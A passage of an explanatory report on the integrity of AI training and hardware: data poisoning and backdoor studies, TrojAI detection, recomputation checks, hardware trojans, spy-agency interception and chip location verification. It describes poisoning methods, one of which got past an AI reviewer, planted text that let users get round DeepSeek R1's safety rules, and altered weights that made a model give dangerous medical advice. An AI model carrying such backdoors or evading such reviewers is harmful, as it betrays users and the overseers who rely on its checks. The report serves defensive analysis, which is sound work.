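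Antiy's larger claim is that SentinelOne's report was psychological warfare, meant to convince America's adversaries that resistance is hopeless. It notes that SentinelOne published during a tense period between the United States and Iran, used words such as "nightmare" and earns money from US government contracts. Antiy offers no direct evidence of coordination, and the timing may have a more ordinary explanation. A SentinelOne researcher had found the sample in 2019, but the firm says it could not decipher it until it tried using AI. Antiy is not neutral either, as the two companies have criticised each other for years. But the disclosure could have the effect Antiy describes whatever its motive. Zero Day calls the revelations a reminder to Iranian engineers that nothing in their programme is out of reach.

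### Poisoning a model

Small random errors that could spoil an engineering simulation may matter less in AI training, which already uses low-precision arithmetic and averages over huge amounts of data. Systematic errors are more dangerous. An attacker can also tamper with the training data, because a model learns its behaviour from data that its developer did not write.

Banerjee and Aarne rank attacks on a model's integrity by how hard they are to carry out. The table lists them with the easiest first.

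| Attack | Effect on the model | How easily a developer could detect it, in Banerjee and Aarne's view |
|---|---|---|
| Model sabotage | Less capable, reliable or efficient | Fairly easily, with standard performance tests |
| Systematic bias | Slanted answers on political subjects | Fairly easily, by asking many questions |
| Basic backdoor | Misbehaves only when it meets a trigger | With difficulty, since it looks normal in most tests |
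| Secret loyalty | Works for the attacker without any trigger | With great difficulty; current models lack the ability |

The easiest attacks are therefore also the easiest to detect. But the judgement about model sabotage may be too optimistic, because a performance test can show that a model is disappointing but not why, and experiments often disappoint without any sabotage. The users of fast16's target programs were probably in a similar position. Attacks that slow a developer down by planting bugs in its training software would be the closest match to fast16. Banerjee and Aarne leave these out, but call them "quite plausible" in an arms race.

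A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a particular word or situation sets off. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant one in a language model. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. One hundred documents did not work reliably. With 250, models of every size learned the backdoor, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

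That result surprised people because many had assumed an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. But the behaviour in the main experiment was harmless, since the model only produced gibberish after a trigger phrase. Nobody knows whether 250 documents could teach a model to write subtly insecure code for one government's agencies while otherwise passing every test. Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a few samples can poison a model of any size, but frontier models are far larger than any it tested. They also cite a separate study of 24 models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones.

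Outsiders can poison web pages and public code without breaking into anything, but they cannot be sure that the developer will collect their text or that it will survive filtering. An insider can see the filters and tamper with the smaller, private datasets that developers use late in training. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check these datasets less carefully. They describe a recent method, Phantom Transfer, in which the poisoned examples got past an AI reviewer that had been told how the attack worked and what to look for.

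### Has a state done it?

Nobody has publicly shown that a state sabotaged a frontier training run. The known cases involve individuals. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a pseudonymous security researcher planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then get around the model's safety rules. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, fired an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. The company denied reports of enormous losses and said its commercial models were unaffected.

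The lack of a known state case is only limited reassurance, because the public record would probably look much the same if one or two attempts had already taken place. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that states would bother at current capability levels, which is one reason to think there have been none. But fast16 stayed out of public view for some twenty years, and developers have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a spoiled run.

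### Testing for backdoors

In 2020 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began the TrojAI programme to find out whether tests could reveal a backdoor in a finished model. Its evaluators trained large collections of clean and backdoored models, and competing teams wrote software to tell them apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches.

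*Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and works best on small models, especially when there are comparable models to learn from, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the more successful approach in the competitions as models grew, but it needs far more computing. Ordinary language contains so many possible triggers that the report calls today's biggest language models a "security crisis".

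Reese and colleagues report that in the main competition on language models, where each backdoor's trigger had to work more than 95 percent of the time, four teams' detectors perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones. When the evaluators tried those detectors on twelve models whose triggers worked less often, the results ranged widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In an earlier competition with question-answering models, scores had fallen only slightly in a similar test. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result matters because an attacker whose backdoor will have thousands of chances to fire does not need it to work every time.

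Even a model that nobody has tampered with can have faults that resemble backdoors. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such faults "natural trojans", because an attacker can exploit them much like a planted backdoor and detectors can confuse the two. A positive test is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Even when the backdoor is real, no method is certain to remove it without damaging the rest of the model.

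The programme did not study models above about seven billion parameters, so the public evidence on detection, like the evidence on poisoning, covers only models much smaller than those at the frontier.

### Keeping bad data and code out

Since tests of the finished model are unreliable, developers have to protect the process that produces it. *Data provenance* means recording where each piece of training data came from, when it was collected and what happened to it afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping datasets in storage that nobody can overwrite and recalculating their *hashes*, short digital fingerprints that change if the data changes. These records would reveal changes made to a dataset after collection, but not that a web page was already poisoned when the developer copied it. They would still help investigators find that page later.

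Filters are meant to catch that page, but Banerjee and Aarne show how accurate they would have to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, which are fragments of words. By their estimate, 250 poisoned documents contain about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9 percent of the poison, the attacker has to supply a thousand times as much for the same amount to get through:

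287,000 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 287 million tokens

That is only about 0.0003 percent of the training data. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the poisoning study. Nobody has tested that assumption. Still, a thousandfold increase is a real obstacle, because an attacker would now need to publish roughly 250,000 documents without anyone noticing the pattern. Stricter filters also throw away good data, which makes the model worse.

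*Separation of duties* means that no one can make an important change alone. For example, one engineer might propose a change to a dataset and a second would have to approve it. Banerjee and Aarne would apply this rule to datasets, filters and the release of new models. They would also split the work on filters between teams so that no insider knows the whole system. They admit that this slows everyone down and leaves a few people with unusual power. It also does little to stop an executive who can override the controls, or an attacker who has stolen both engineers' credentials.

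*Signed software* carries a cryptographic mark that shows who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. A developer can sign its training programs and each saved copy of the model. If an attacker swaps the finished weights for a poisoned set, the signature no longer matches. Symantec similarly advises defending against a modern fast16 by listing the drivers on every machine, investigating any that are unsigned or unfamiliar, and blocking unapproved programs. But signatures fail if the attacker has the signing key. Stuxnet's creators signed some of its drivers with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies.

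A buyer has fewer options because it cannot inspect the developer's records. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have them check one another's work. They also recommend treating a model as untrusted even after it passes its tests, by limiting what it can do and monitoring its output. These measures can limit what a backdoor achieves even when they don't reveal it.

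### Checking by recomputation

Recomputation is the most direct defence against corrupted arithmetic. The developer picks some steps of a training run at random, repeats them on other machines and compares the results.

Suppose that an attacker has corrupted 100 steps and that the developer rechecks each step with a probability of 1 percent. Any one corrupted step then has a 99 percent chance of escaping. The chance that all 100 escape is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 percent, so the chance of catching at least one is

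1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If the developer rechecks 3 percent of steps, the chance of catching at least one of 100 corrupted steps rises to 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. This takes only roughly 3 percent more computing. The chance is lower if the attacker needs to corrupt fewer steps, falling to about 26 percent for ten.

The calculation also assumes that a recheck always exposes a corrupted step. It won't if the checking machine has the same fault, because both machines will give the same wrong answer. Let *f* be the share of checking machines that the attacker has also infected. If the developer assigns rechecks at random, the chance of detection at a 1 percent recheck rate becomes 1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − *f*))^100. The table gives the results for both recheck rates.

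| Share of checking machines with the same fault | Chance of detection, rechecking 1% of steps | Chance of detection, rechecking 3% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 95% |
| Half | 39% | 78% |
| Nine in ten | 10% | 26% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, more checking does not help, because every answer would match even if the developer repeated every step of the run. fast16 seems to have been designed to create this situation. But it stayed within the victim's local network, so a clean computer elsewhere would have given a different answer. The machines used for checking should therefore have separate networks, administrators and software, and ideally different chips, in case somebody altered the circuits themselves.

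Checking for tampering by repeating training steps is difficult in practice. The developer needs a record of the model and data at each step it repeats, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that recording every step would strain storage. Two runs without tampering may also differ slightly, because thousands of chips can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. The developer must either make its training exactly repeatable, which is difficult, or accept small differences, which could let an attacker make small changes undetected.

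Recomputation also cannot detect poisoned data. If a clean machine repeats a training step on a poisoned document, it will get the same result, and the check will pass.

### When the hardware makes mistakes by itself

If a recheck finds a mismatch, the most likely cause is a bad chip. Some processors occasionally give a wrong answer without crashing or reporting an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Google engineers reported finding a few processor cores (the individual calculating units of a processor) with this fault in every several thousand machines.

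Large training runs use so many chips that these errors become routine. In its 2023 technical report on its Gemini models, Google said it expected one to affect training every week or two. At that rate, a 65-day run of similar scale would have about five to nine incidents with no attacker involved. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 accelerators, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed six of them to silent data corruption, a count that excludes any corruption it did not notice.

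Frequent innocent errors make it easy to overlook a deliberate one. Because every hour of delay is expensive, it is sensible to take a suspect machine out of service and restart from the last good copy, but this can destroy evidence of tampering. Developers who tolerate small mismatches to avoid constant false alarms will also miss some tampering.

Engineers can narrow down the cause by repeating the calculation on different machines. If the error appears only on one processor, whatever software it runs, the processor is probably faulty. If it appears on many machines running the same software, a bug or sabotage is more likely. Google's Gemini team has already used such exact replays to find faulty hardware, and security teams could use the same tools. The tools would not show who was to blame, because a planted bug can look just like an accidental one, and a chip with a hidden malicious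 circuit may behave like a defective chip.

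## Can chips be tampered with before delivery, and could a buyer tell?

Many parties handle an AI accelerator before anyone switches it on, and several of them could alter it. The buyer has few ways to detect tampering. A hidden circuit triggered only by a rare signal will pass ordinary tests, and the most reliable way to look for one destroys the chip.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a deployed AI accelerator. There is much better evidence of other tampering. Attackers have altered *firmware*, the built-in software that starts and controls a device, and American spies have intercepted network equipment on its way to customers.

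### From design to installation

If a designer plants a trojan, every copy of the chip carries it. Designers buy circuit blocks and design software from other firms, so an attacker could plant a trojan through one of those suppliers instead.

The finished design goes to the foundry as a layout file, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person with access to this file could change it. That person might be a foundry employee, or a hacker who has broken into the system customers use to submit designs. The foundry would then make the altered chip as usual, and nobody else there would have to know about the change.

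The packager receives finished circuits, so it has little chance to change them, though it could in principle add or swap a component while joining the processor to its memory. The server maker has more opportunity. A single AI server can contain parts from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware, according to *AI is Critical Infrastructure* by Eclypsium, which sells products that check such parts. One such part is the *baseboard management controller*, a small computer that lets administrators run the server remotely. In August 2026 the security firm runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from Dell, Supermicro, Huawei and other makers, and found about 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*.

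A shipping company could hand the crate to an intelligence service for a few days. Finally, the installer loads firmware and chooses the security settings, and a careless technician can do as much harm at this stage as a malicious one. Eclypsium demonstrated the risk on an Nvidia platform in October 2026. On a server with certain protections switched off, its researchers changed a model's weights in memory, working from a management controller or similar auxiliary processor. The model then told a user with chest pain to stay at home, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The attack took less than a minute. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. Two independent experts found the work credible, but no one had caught the attack in real use.

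The three methods differ in cost and in which buyers they affect. Interception only gives an attacker access to the hardware. The attacker still has to install something, usually altered firmware or an extra component.

| | Hardware trojan | Altered firmware | Interception in transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High: needs access to the design or layout file and expert knowledge of the chip, and the attacker cannot fix mistakes later | Lower: needs access to the vendor, its update system or the machine, and the attacker can revise the code | Moderate: needs agents, a workshop and a way to divert each shipment |
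| Reach | Every chip made from the altered design | One machine, or every machine that accepts an update | The chosen customer |
| Risk of exposure | Few people can look, but the evidence is permanent and in every copy | Anyone who copies the firmware can study it, though the attacker may be able to erase it | Few machines carry the implant, but the delay or the device's own signals may give it away |

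A trojan's wide reach can be a drawback for the attacker. Friendly governments and companies buy the same accelerators as the intended victim, so altering the design also weakens computers on the attacker's own side. A state that wants to harm one rival would probably prefer to intercept chips in transit or tamper with firmware.

### What spy agencies have done

The strongest evidence of tampering before delivery is an internal NSA newsletter article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010). It describes how NSA staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers, took them to a secret location, installed beacons that would contact the agency, then repackaged the devices and sent them on. One beacon took several months to make contact. The NSA knew the device was bound for Syria's state telecoms company, but only then discovered that the country's mobile phone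 network used the same equipment. The agency could now collect records of who called whom and where they were.

An NSA briefing (2013) describes another case, with the names blacked out. Analysts found plans for a classified internet telephone network, traced an equipment order to a vendor in China, and passed the details to a team overseas that intercepted the shipment. Such interceptions can happen without the vendor's knowledge. Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* reports that Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, recognised its logo on a box in an NSA photograph and complained to the US president.

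These operations were espionage, but according to the article they "pre-position access points" inside difficult networks, and such access can also be used for sabotage. The documents show that a capable state has repeatedly intercepted equipment and thought it worth the trouble. Because they are more than a decade old and concern network equipment, they do not show that anyone is intercepting AI servers today.

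Other countries have tried similar things. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, which draws on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reports that French intelligence supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002 and could read everything on them by 2004. Germany's foreign intelligence service set up front companies to get into the computer component supply chain. The claim about France comes from a source with only indirect access, and neither agency commented.

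The evidence on firmware is also fairly good. US intelligence documents from 2012 appear to describe malicious start-up firmware written by China's People's Liberation Army, along with a separate Russian version. They also list two commercial firmware brands as "compromised", but The Intercept warns that this may mean only that American spies knew of flaws in them. In 2015 the Russian security firm Kaspersky disclosed malicious hard-drive firmware used by a hacking operation it named Equation Group. Such firmware is valuable to an attacker because it survives wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system.

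### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek claimed that the Chinese military had put tiny spy chips on server motherboards during manufacture in China. According to *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (Meyer, 2018), the boards came from Supermicro, a Californian company, and were bound for American military and intelligence agencies as well as firms such as Apple. Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources and said the operation had reached more than 30 companies.

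Apple, Amazon and Supermicro immediately denied Bloomberg's story. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials, though they had not held an official investigation first, as ITPro's *Supermicro finds no evidence of China spy chip infiltration* notes. Supermicro hired the investigations firm Nardello & Co, which found no malicious chips. An audit paid for by the accused company is not conclusive, but two of Bloomberg's few named sources also doubted the story. In December 2018, Fleishman (2018) wrote that no news outlet or security researcher had independently confirmed it.

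In 2021 the same journalists made broader claims. They wrote that in 2010 the Pentagon had found thousands of servers sending network data to China because of secret chips, that Intel had suffered a similar incident in 2014, and that the FBI had begun monitoring some Supermicro employees in 2012. One security executive told Bloomberg that the US Air Force had briefed him about a chip built into a board's design. The theory was that China had infiltrated Supermicro or one of its contractors, and the trade publication DCD noted that nobody was accusing the company itself of wrongdoing.

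Supermicro (2021) called Bloomberg's story a "mishmash" of old allegations and said the government had never contacted it about any such investigation. It acknowledged that an Intel employee had once raised a concern, which it could not verify but had acted on. The NSA said it could not confirm that the new incident Bloomberg described had occurred.

Some of Bloomberg's sources may have been describing real investigations, or real tampering of a different kind. But nobody has publicly produced one of the spy chips, which counts heavily against the original story because any owner of an affected server could photograph the chip and take it apart. The story is therefore poor evidence that China has tampered with boards at the factory, though it is better evidence that suspicion can harm a supplier. Fleishman reports that Supermicro's shares fell by more than 40 percent after the first article,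 and the company later moved manufacturing out of China because its customers were worried.

Even the security researcher Nicholas Weaver, who dismissed the story, told The Intercept that an attack like the one it described would have worked.

### Looking for a trojan under the microscope

Researchers have shown in the laboratory that trojans are feasible. Dorschel and colleagues cite an earlier project in which researchers inserted a trojan into a finished layout and had the chip made. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest over layouts for a 7-nanometre process, which is much closer to the technology of current accelerators. Twenty-three designers in four teams tried to leave no room for a trojan, and three experts tried to insert one. The experts could exploit some weakness in even the best-defended layouts.

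The most useful public test of whether trojans can be found in manufactured chips comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a paper Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented in 2023. They used four chips, each from a different manufacturing generation. They could not alter the finished silicon, so one team changed the design files at ten random places per chip to create mismatches. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the second team then looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

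The searchers ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose its lowest layer, where they could see the *standard cells*, small ready-made circuits that each perform one logical operation. They photographed this layer with a scanning electron microscope and lined up thousands of images with the design file. Software then checked whether each cell looked like others with the same label.

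| Generation | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

Overall the team found 37 of 40 changes, or 92.5 percent, and wrongly flagged about 0.015 percent of cells. Because there were millions of cells, that low rate still produced 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by specks of dust and debris. On the 28-nanometre chip, only seven of the 367 cells the software flagged were real changes, or about one in 52. This is tolerable if an analyst can dismiss most of the flagged cells at a glance.

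In all three misses, the first team had swapped a cell on the newest chip for one of a different type. Puschner and colleagues hoped that better microscopes and software would solve the problem. Dorschel and colleagues then tested improved software on the same images. It compared the positions of *vias*, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and missed none of the 40 changes, though it raised more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip.

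But they also found a more basic problem. On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs of cells perform different operations but have identical patterns of dots, so software that relies on those patterns cannot tell the two cells in a pair apart. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. The random changes in the original test happened not to include such a pair.

Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of a small processor to see what an attacker might gain. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version made it treat every program as if it had full administrative rights. They did not manufacture the altered chip, and they admit that the fault would become obvious as soon as a program tried to use rights it should not have. A trojan that was harder to notice would need a trigger, which would require many more swaps.

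Designers can remedy this by avoiding the nine cell types involved, which increased the test design's area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. An attacker could still insert those cells, but they would stand out because no legitimate cell on the chip would look like them.

The method has two larger drawbacks for someone buying AI accelerators. It needs the design file, which tells the software what each cell should be, and chip designers guard these files closely. Even a buyer who obtained the file would still have to trust the designer, because a trojan in the original design would match the file. The test is therefore much more useful to a designer checking its foundry's work than to a customer worried about tampering by the designer.

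It also scales badly. The 28-nanometre chip took about 36 hours to photograph, for an area of less than one square millimetre. Nvidia's H100 measures about 814 square millimetres. At the same speed one microscope would need

36 ÷ 0.962 × 814 ≈ 30,500 hours

or about three and a half years. Several faster microscopes would shorten that, but the H100's features are also much smaller, and Dorschel and colleagues expect similar-looking cells to become more common as features shrink.

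Inspection methods that leave the chip intact cannot yet replace destructive ones. X-ray imaging at the necessary detail currently requires a particle accelerator, and infrared imaging is too coarse.

### Sampling a delivery

Since inspection destroys the chip, a buyer can only inspect a few from each delivery. How much this tells the buyer depends on who did the tampering. If someone altered the layout file, every chip has the same trojan, and one chip chosen at random is enough as long as the inspection works. If spies opened a few crates, the sample will probably miss them. Suppose the buyer takes apart 50 chips from a large delivery of which one in a thousand carries an implant. The chance of picking at least one of those is

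1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5%

At one in ten, the chance would be over 99 percent. Destructive sampling is therefore a reasonable check on the foundry and packager, but nearly useless against interception. The buyer should choose the sample itself, after delivery, so that nobody can supply clean chips for testing. Opening and photographing every server is a better check for interception. It destroys nothing, but it reveals only additions visible on the board.

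### What a buyer can check electronically

Most practical defences begin with a *root of trust*, a small component that runs first when the device starts. The manufacturer fixes its code in the chip so that nobody can rewrite it later. The root of trust checks the signature on the next piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. That piece checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system.

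Signed firmware is useful because a machine that checks signatures will reject code that an intruder has changed. This protects the chip from the server maker's workshop onwards, including in transit. It does not help if a government orders the vendor to sign malicious code, or if someone steals the vendor's signing key. An attacker may also be able to install a properly signed old version with a known flaw, unless the device blocks downgrades.

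Attestation lets someone outside the machine check the result. As the device starts, it records a hash of each piece of firmware. The buyer then sends it a random number, which the device signs together with the hashes. It signs with a private key that should never leave the chip. The random number stops an impostor from replaying an old answer. The buyer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. Declared functions for tracking or disabling a chip depend on much the same mechanisms.

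If spies have altered a server's firmware, the server should fail this check, provided the device measures the part they altered. An extra component that nobody measures could go unnoticed. The hashes also don't describe the chip's circuits, so a chip with a hardware trojan would still pass if its firmware was approved. A check at start-up reveals little about later changes in memory, such as those Eclypsium made to a running model.

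Verifying a chip's identity also depends on its private key staying secret. If a state extracts the key, other equipment can impersonate the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

Provenance records track parts as they move between companies, listing who made each part, who handled it and when, ideally by serial number. A large buyer may make them a condition of purchase. In November 2026 a smuggled rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, where a local firm had pledged it as security for a bank loan. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received the rack in late 2025, according to NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*. The records identified the last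 known buyer but did not stop the diversion, and the trace began only because the serial numbers appeared in a Chinese regulatory filing. Such records are even less useful against interception, because a crate that spies have opened still arrives at the right address with the right serial numbers, and an unexplained delay may be the only clue.

Mixing suppliers limits the damage if these checks fail. If half of a developer's machines use a different design, a trojan in one design cannot corrupt or disable them all, and the developer can compare the two groups' outputs. But two brands of accelerator may come from the same foundry and packager in Taiwan, and their servers may use the same management controller. The developer has to check who made the parts, and so few companies make some of them that it may find no real alternative.

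### Could two rivals trust the same data centre?

If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, each could prove what its chips had been doing by declaring the work and letting a verifier repeat parts of it. The verifier would need a data centre that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers "a tall order". Each side would be handing over secret code and data, and each would suspect any hardware the other had touched.

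Getting an answer both countries can trust is the easier half of the problem. Each country could bring machines it trusts. They would then run the same calculation on both sets and compare the results. If the results match, each side can rely on the answer because its own machines produced it too. The two sides would have to agree in advance how large a rounding difference to accept.

Secrecy is harder to protect, and a mixture of suppliers makes it harder still, because one compromised machine is enough to leak the data and any machine supplied by a rival might be compromised. The two countries would have to assume that some of the hardware was compromised and try to prevent it from communicating. They could cut the building off from outside networks, shield it against radio signals, let both sides search everyone who enters, and release only an agreed result. They could also destroy the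 machines afterwards so that nobody could recover the stored data.

This would be too cumbersome for an ordinary commercial data centre, but a verification centre could be much smaller because it would repeat only samples of the declared work. If both sides accepted slower checks, it might even use older, simpler chips, which inspectors have a better chance of examining.

None of this is ready to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists mutually trusted data centres among the projects that need an early start because they will take years. Physical inspections could begin sooner. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Neither country would need to trust the other's chips for this.

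## Do location checks and remote shut-off make AI chips safer?

Buyers may also have to accept openly disclosed controls. The US Congress wants exported AI chips to have some way of checking their location, and one of its members wants them to stop working unless they are licensed. Whether such controls make a chip safer depends on whose security is being considered. The American government sees a location check as a safeguard against smuggling, but the same check would give it information about the business of a cloud company in Malaysia, and an off-switch could let it close that company down.

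The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smugglers still bring them in, though the scale is uncertain. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. In October 2026 Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant next to the computing China already has, according to the news site Infobae. But Nvidia was counting only what authorities and journalists have found, whereas the estimate tries to include what they have missed.

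### Three ways to check where a chip is

Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. The draft allows inspections, company declarations or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

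Inspecting the chips in a data centre in person gives good evidence, but only about the day of the visit. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a reader with no legal training, points out that the March 2026 text refers to "periodic" audits and does not require surprise ones. This matters because an owner with notice can prepare. A smuggler usually has to hide an empty rack, and the obvious way is to fill it with borrowed chips, so inspectors would have to check each chip's identity as well as count the chips.

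A company declaration is a sworn statement that the chips are where they should be. News reports call it an "attestation", a term also used for an unrelated cryptographic check. A declaration costs almost nothing and works only if the company is honest. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Someone willing to forge shipping documents would presumably also sign a false declaration.

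Timed signals are harder to fake, because they rely on the speed of light.

### Timing a signal

Suppose an American regulator wants to know whether a chip sold to a firm in Singapore is still there. As in attestation, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its private key. Here the server is in Singapore, and it also measures how long the reply takes.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the signal has to travel both ways. If the answer arrives within 2 ms, the chip can be no farther away than

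200 km/ms × 2 ms ÷ 2 = 200 km

Now suppose smugglers have moved the chip to Shenzhen in southern China, about 2,600 km away. The quickest possible answer would take

2 × 2,600 km ÷ 200 km/ms = 26 ms

Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would use that figure instead. The conclusion would be the same, because the 2 ms reply would put the chip within 300 km, and a chip in Shenzhen could not reply in under about 17 ms.

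The smugglers can make the chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but they can't make it look nearer, because they can't sign the random number before it arrives or send the answer back faster than light.

Ordinary networks cause delays as well. Cables take detours, routers queue traffic, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. A chip in Singapore with a poor connection might take 30 ms to answer, just as a chip in Shenzhen might. A fast answer therefore shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one does not show where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* likewise describes the method as ruling out distant locations without revealing the exact one.

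Timed signals are usually precise enough, because the regulator only needs to know which country a chip is in. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found them much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify, and precise enough to enforce export controls. The country is harder to confirm near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a reply to a server there within 2 ms would not show that a chip was in Vietnam. The regulator would need a reply within 1.4 ms, or a second server farther south.

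The method depends on the private key staying inside the chip. Without the key, smugglers could put a decoy computer in Singapore, but it would have to forward each random number to the real chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signature. If they extracted the key, the decoy could sign the number itself and answer at once. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that somebody with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, but nobody knows how well it would work on a million chips that age and run at different temperatures.

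Smugglers could also disconnect the chip from the internet, since a cluster can train a model offline. The server would then get no response, and the regulator would not know where the chip had gone, though it would still know which customer to ask. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* similarly argues for using the checks as a warning system that shows a small enforcement agency where to look.

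A chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a processor in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This objection is sound, and the US Commerce Department now has a separate rule on remote access. The article also concludes that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. That objection is weaker, because an occasional timed signal is far less demanding than real-time tracking.

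### Signals or inspectors?

In September 2026, CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a comparison of physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network connections or timed signals. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria.

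They then compared the costs of inspections and timed signals in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. This is plausible, because an inspector has to travel to every site, while a server can check thousands of chips repeatedly at little extra cost.

The ten million scenarios can vary the prices and the amount of smuggling, but they all share the assumptions of the model that generated them, so they are less conclusive than they may sound. Feldgoise also said that timed signals have serious limitations. The researchers recommend using inspections alongside them, especially to follow up suspicious results. This seems sensible, because a slow or missing response gives an inspector a reason to visit, and the inspector can see whether a rack is empty.

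How many smugglers the checks would deter is, in CSET's view, unknowable.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, a free service for monitoring the chips in a data centre, already does part of this job. The operator installs a small program on its servers, which sends data such as the chips' performance, temperature and power use to an Nvidia cloud service. The service also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine, according to Nvidia's technical description of May 2026. Late in 2025 an Nvidia official said the software could estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

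When Nvidia presented the software in December 2025, it stressed that customers could choose whether to use it. But in November 2026, cloud firms in Southeast Asia had to enrol if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Then, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. The announcement said the aim was to "help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Nvidia also promised to keep checking shipped products at customers' sites, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

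Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. This is fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. The operators who installed it while it was voluntary also probably had the least to hide.

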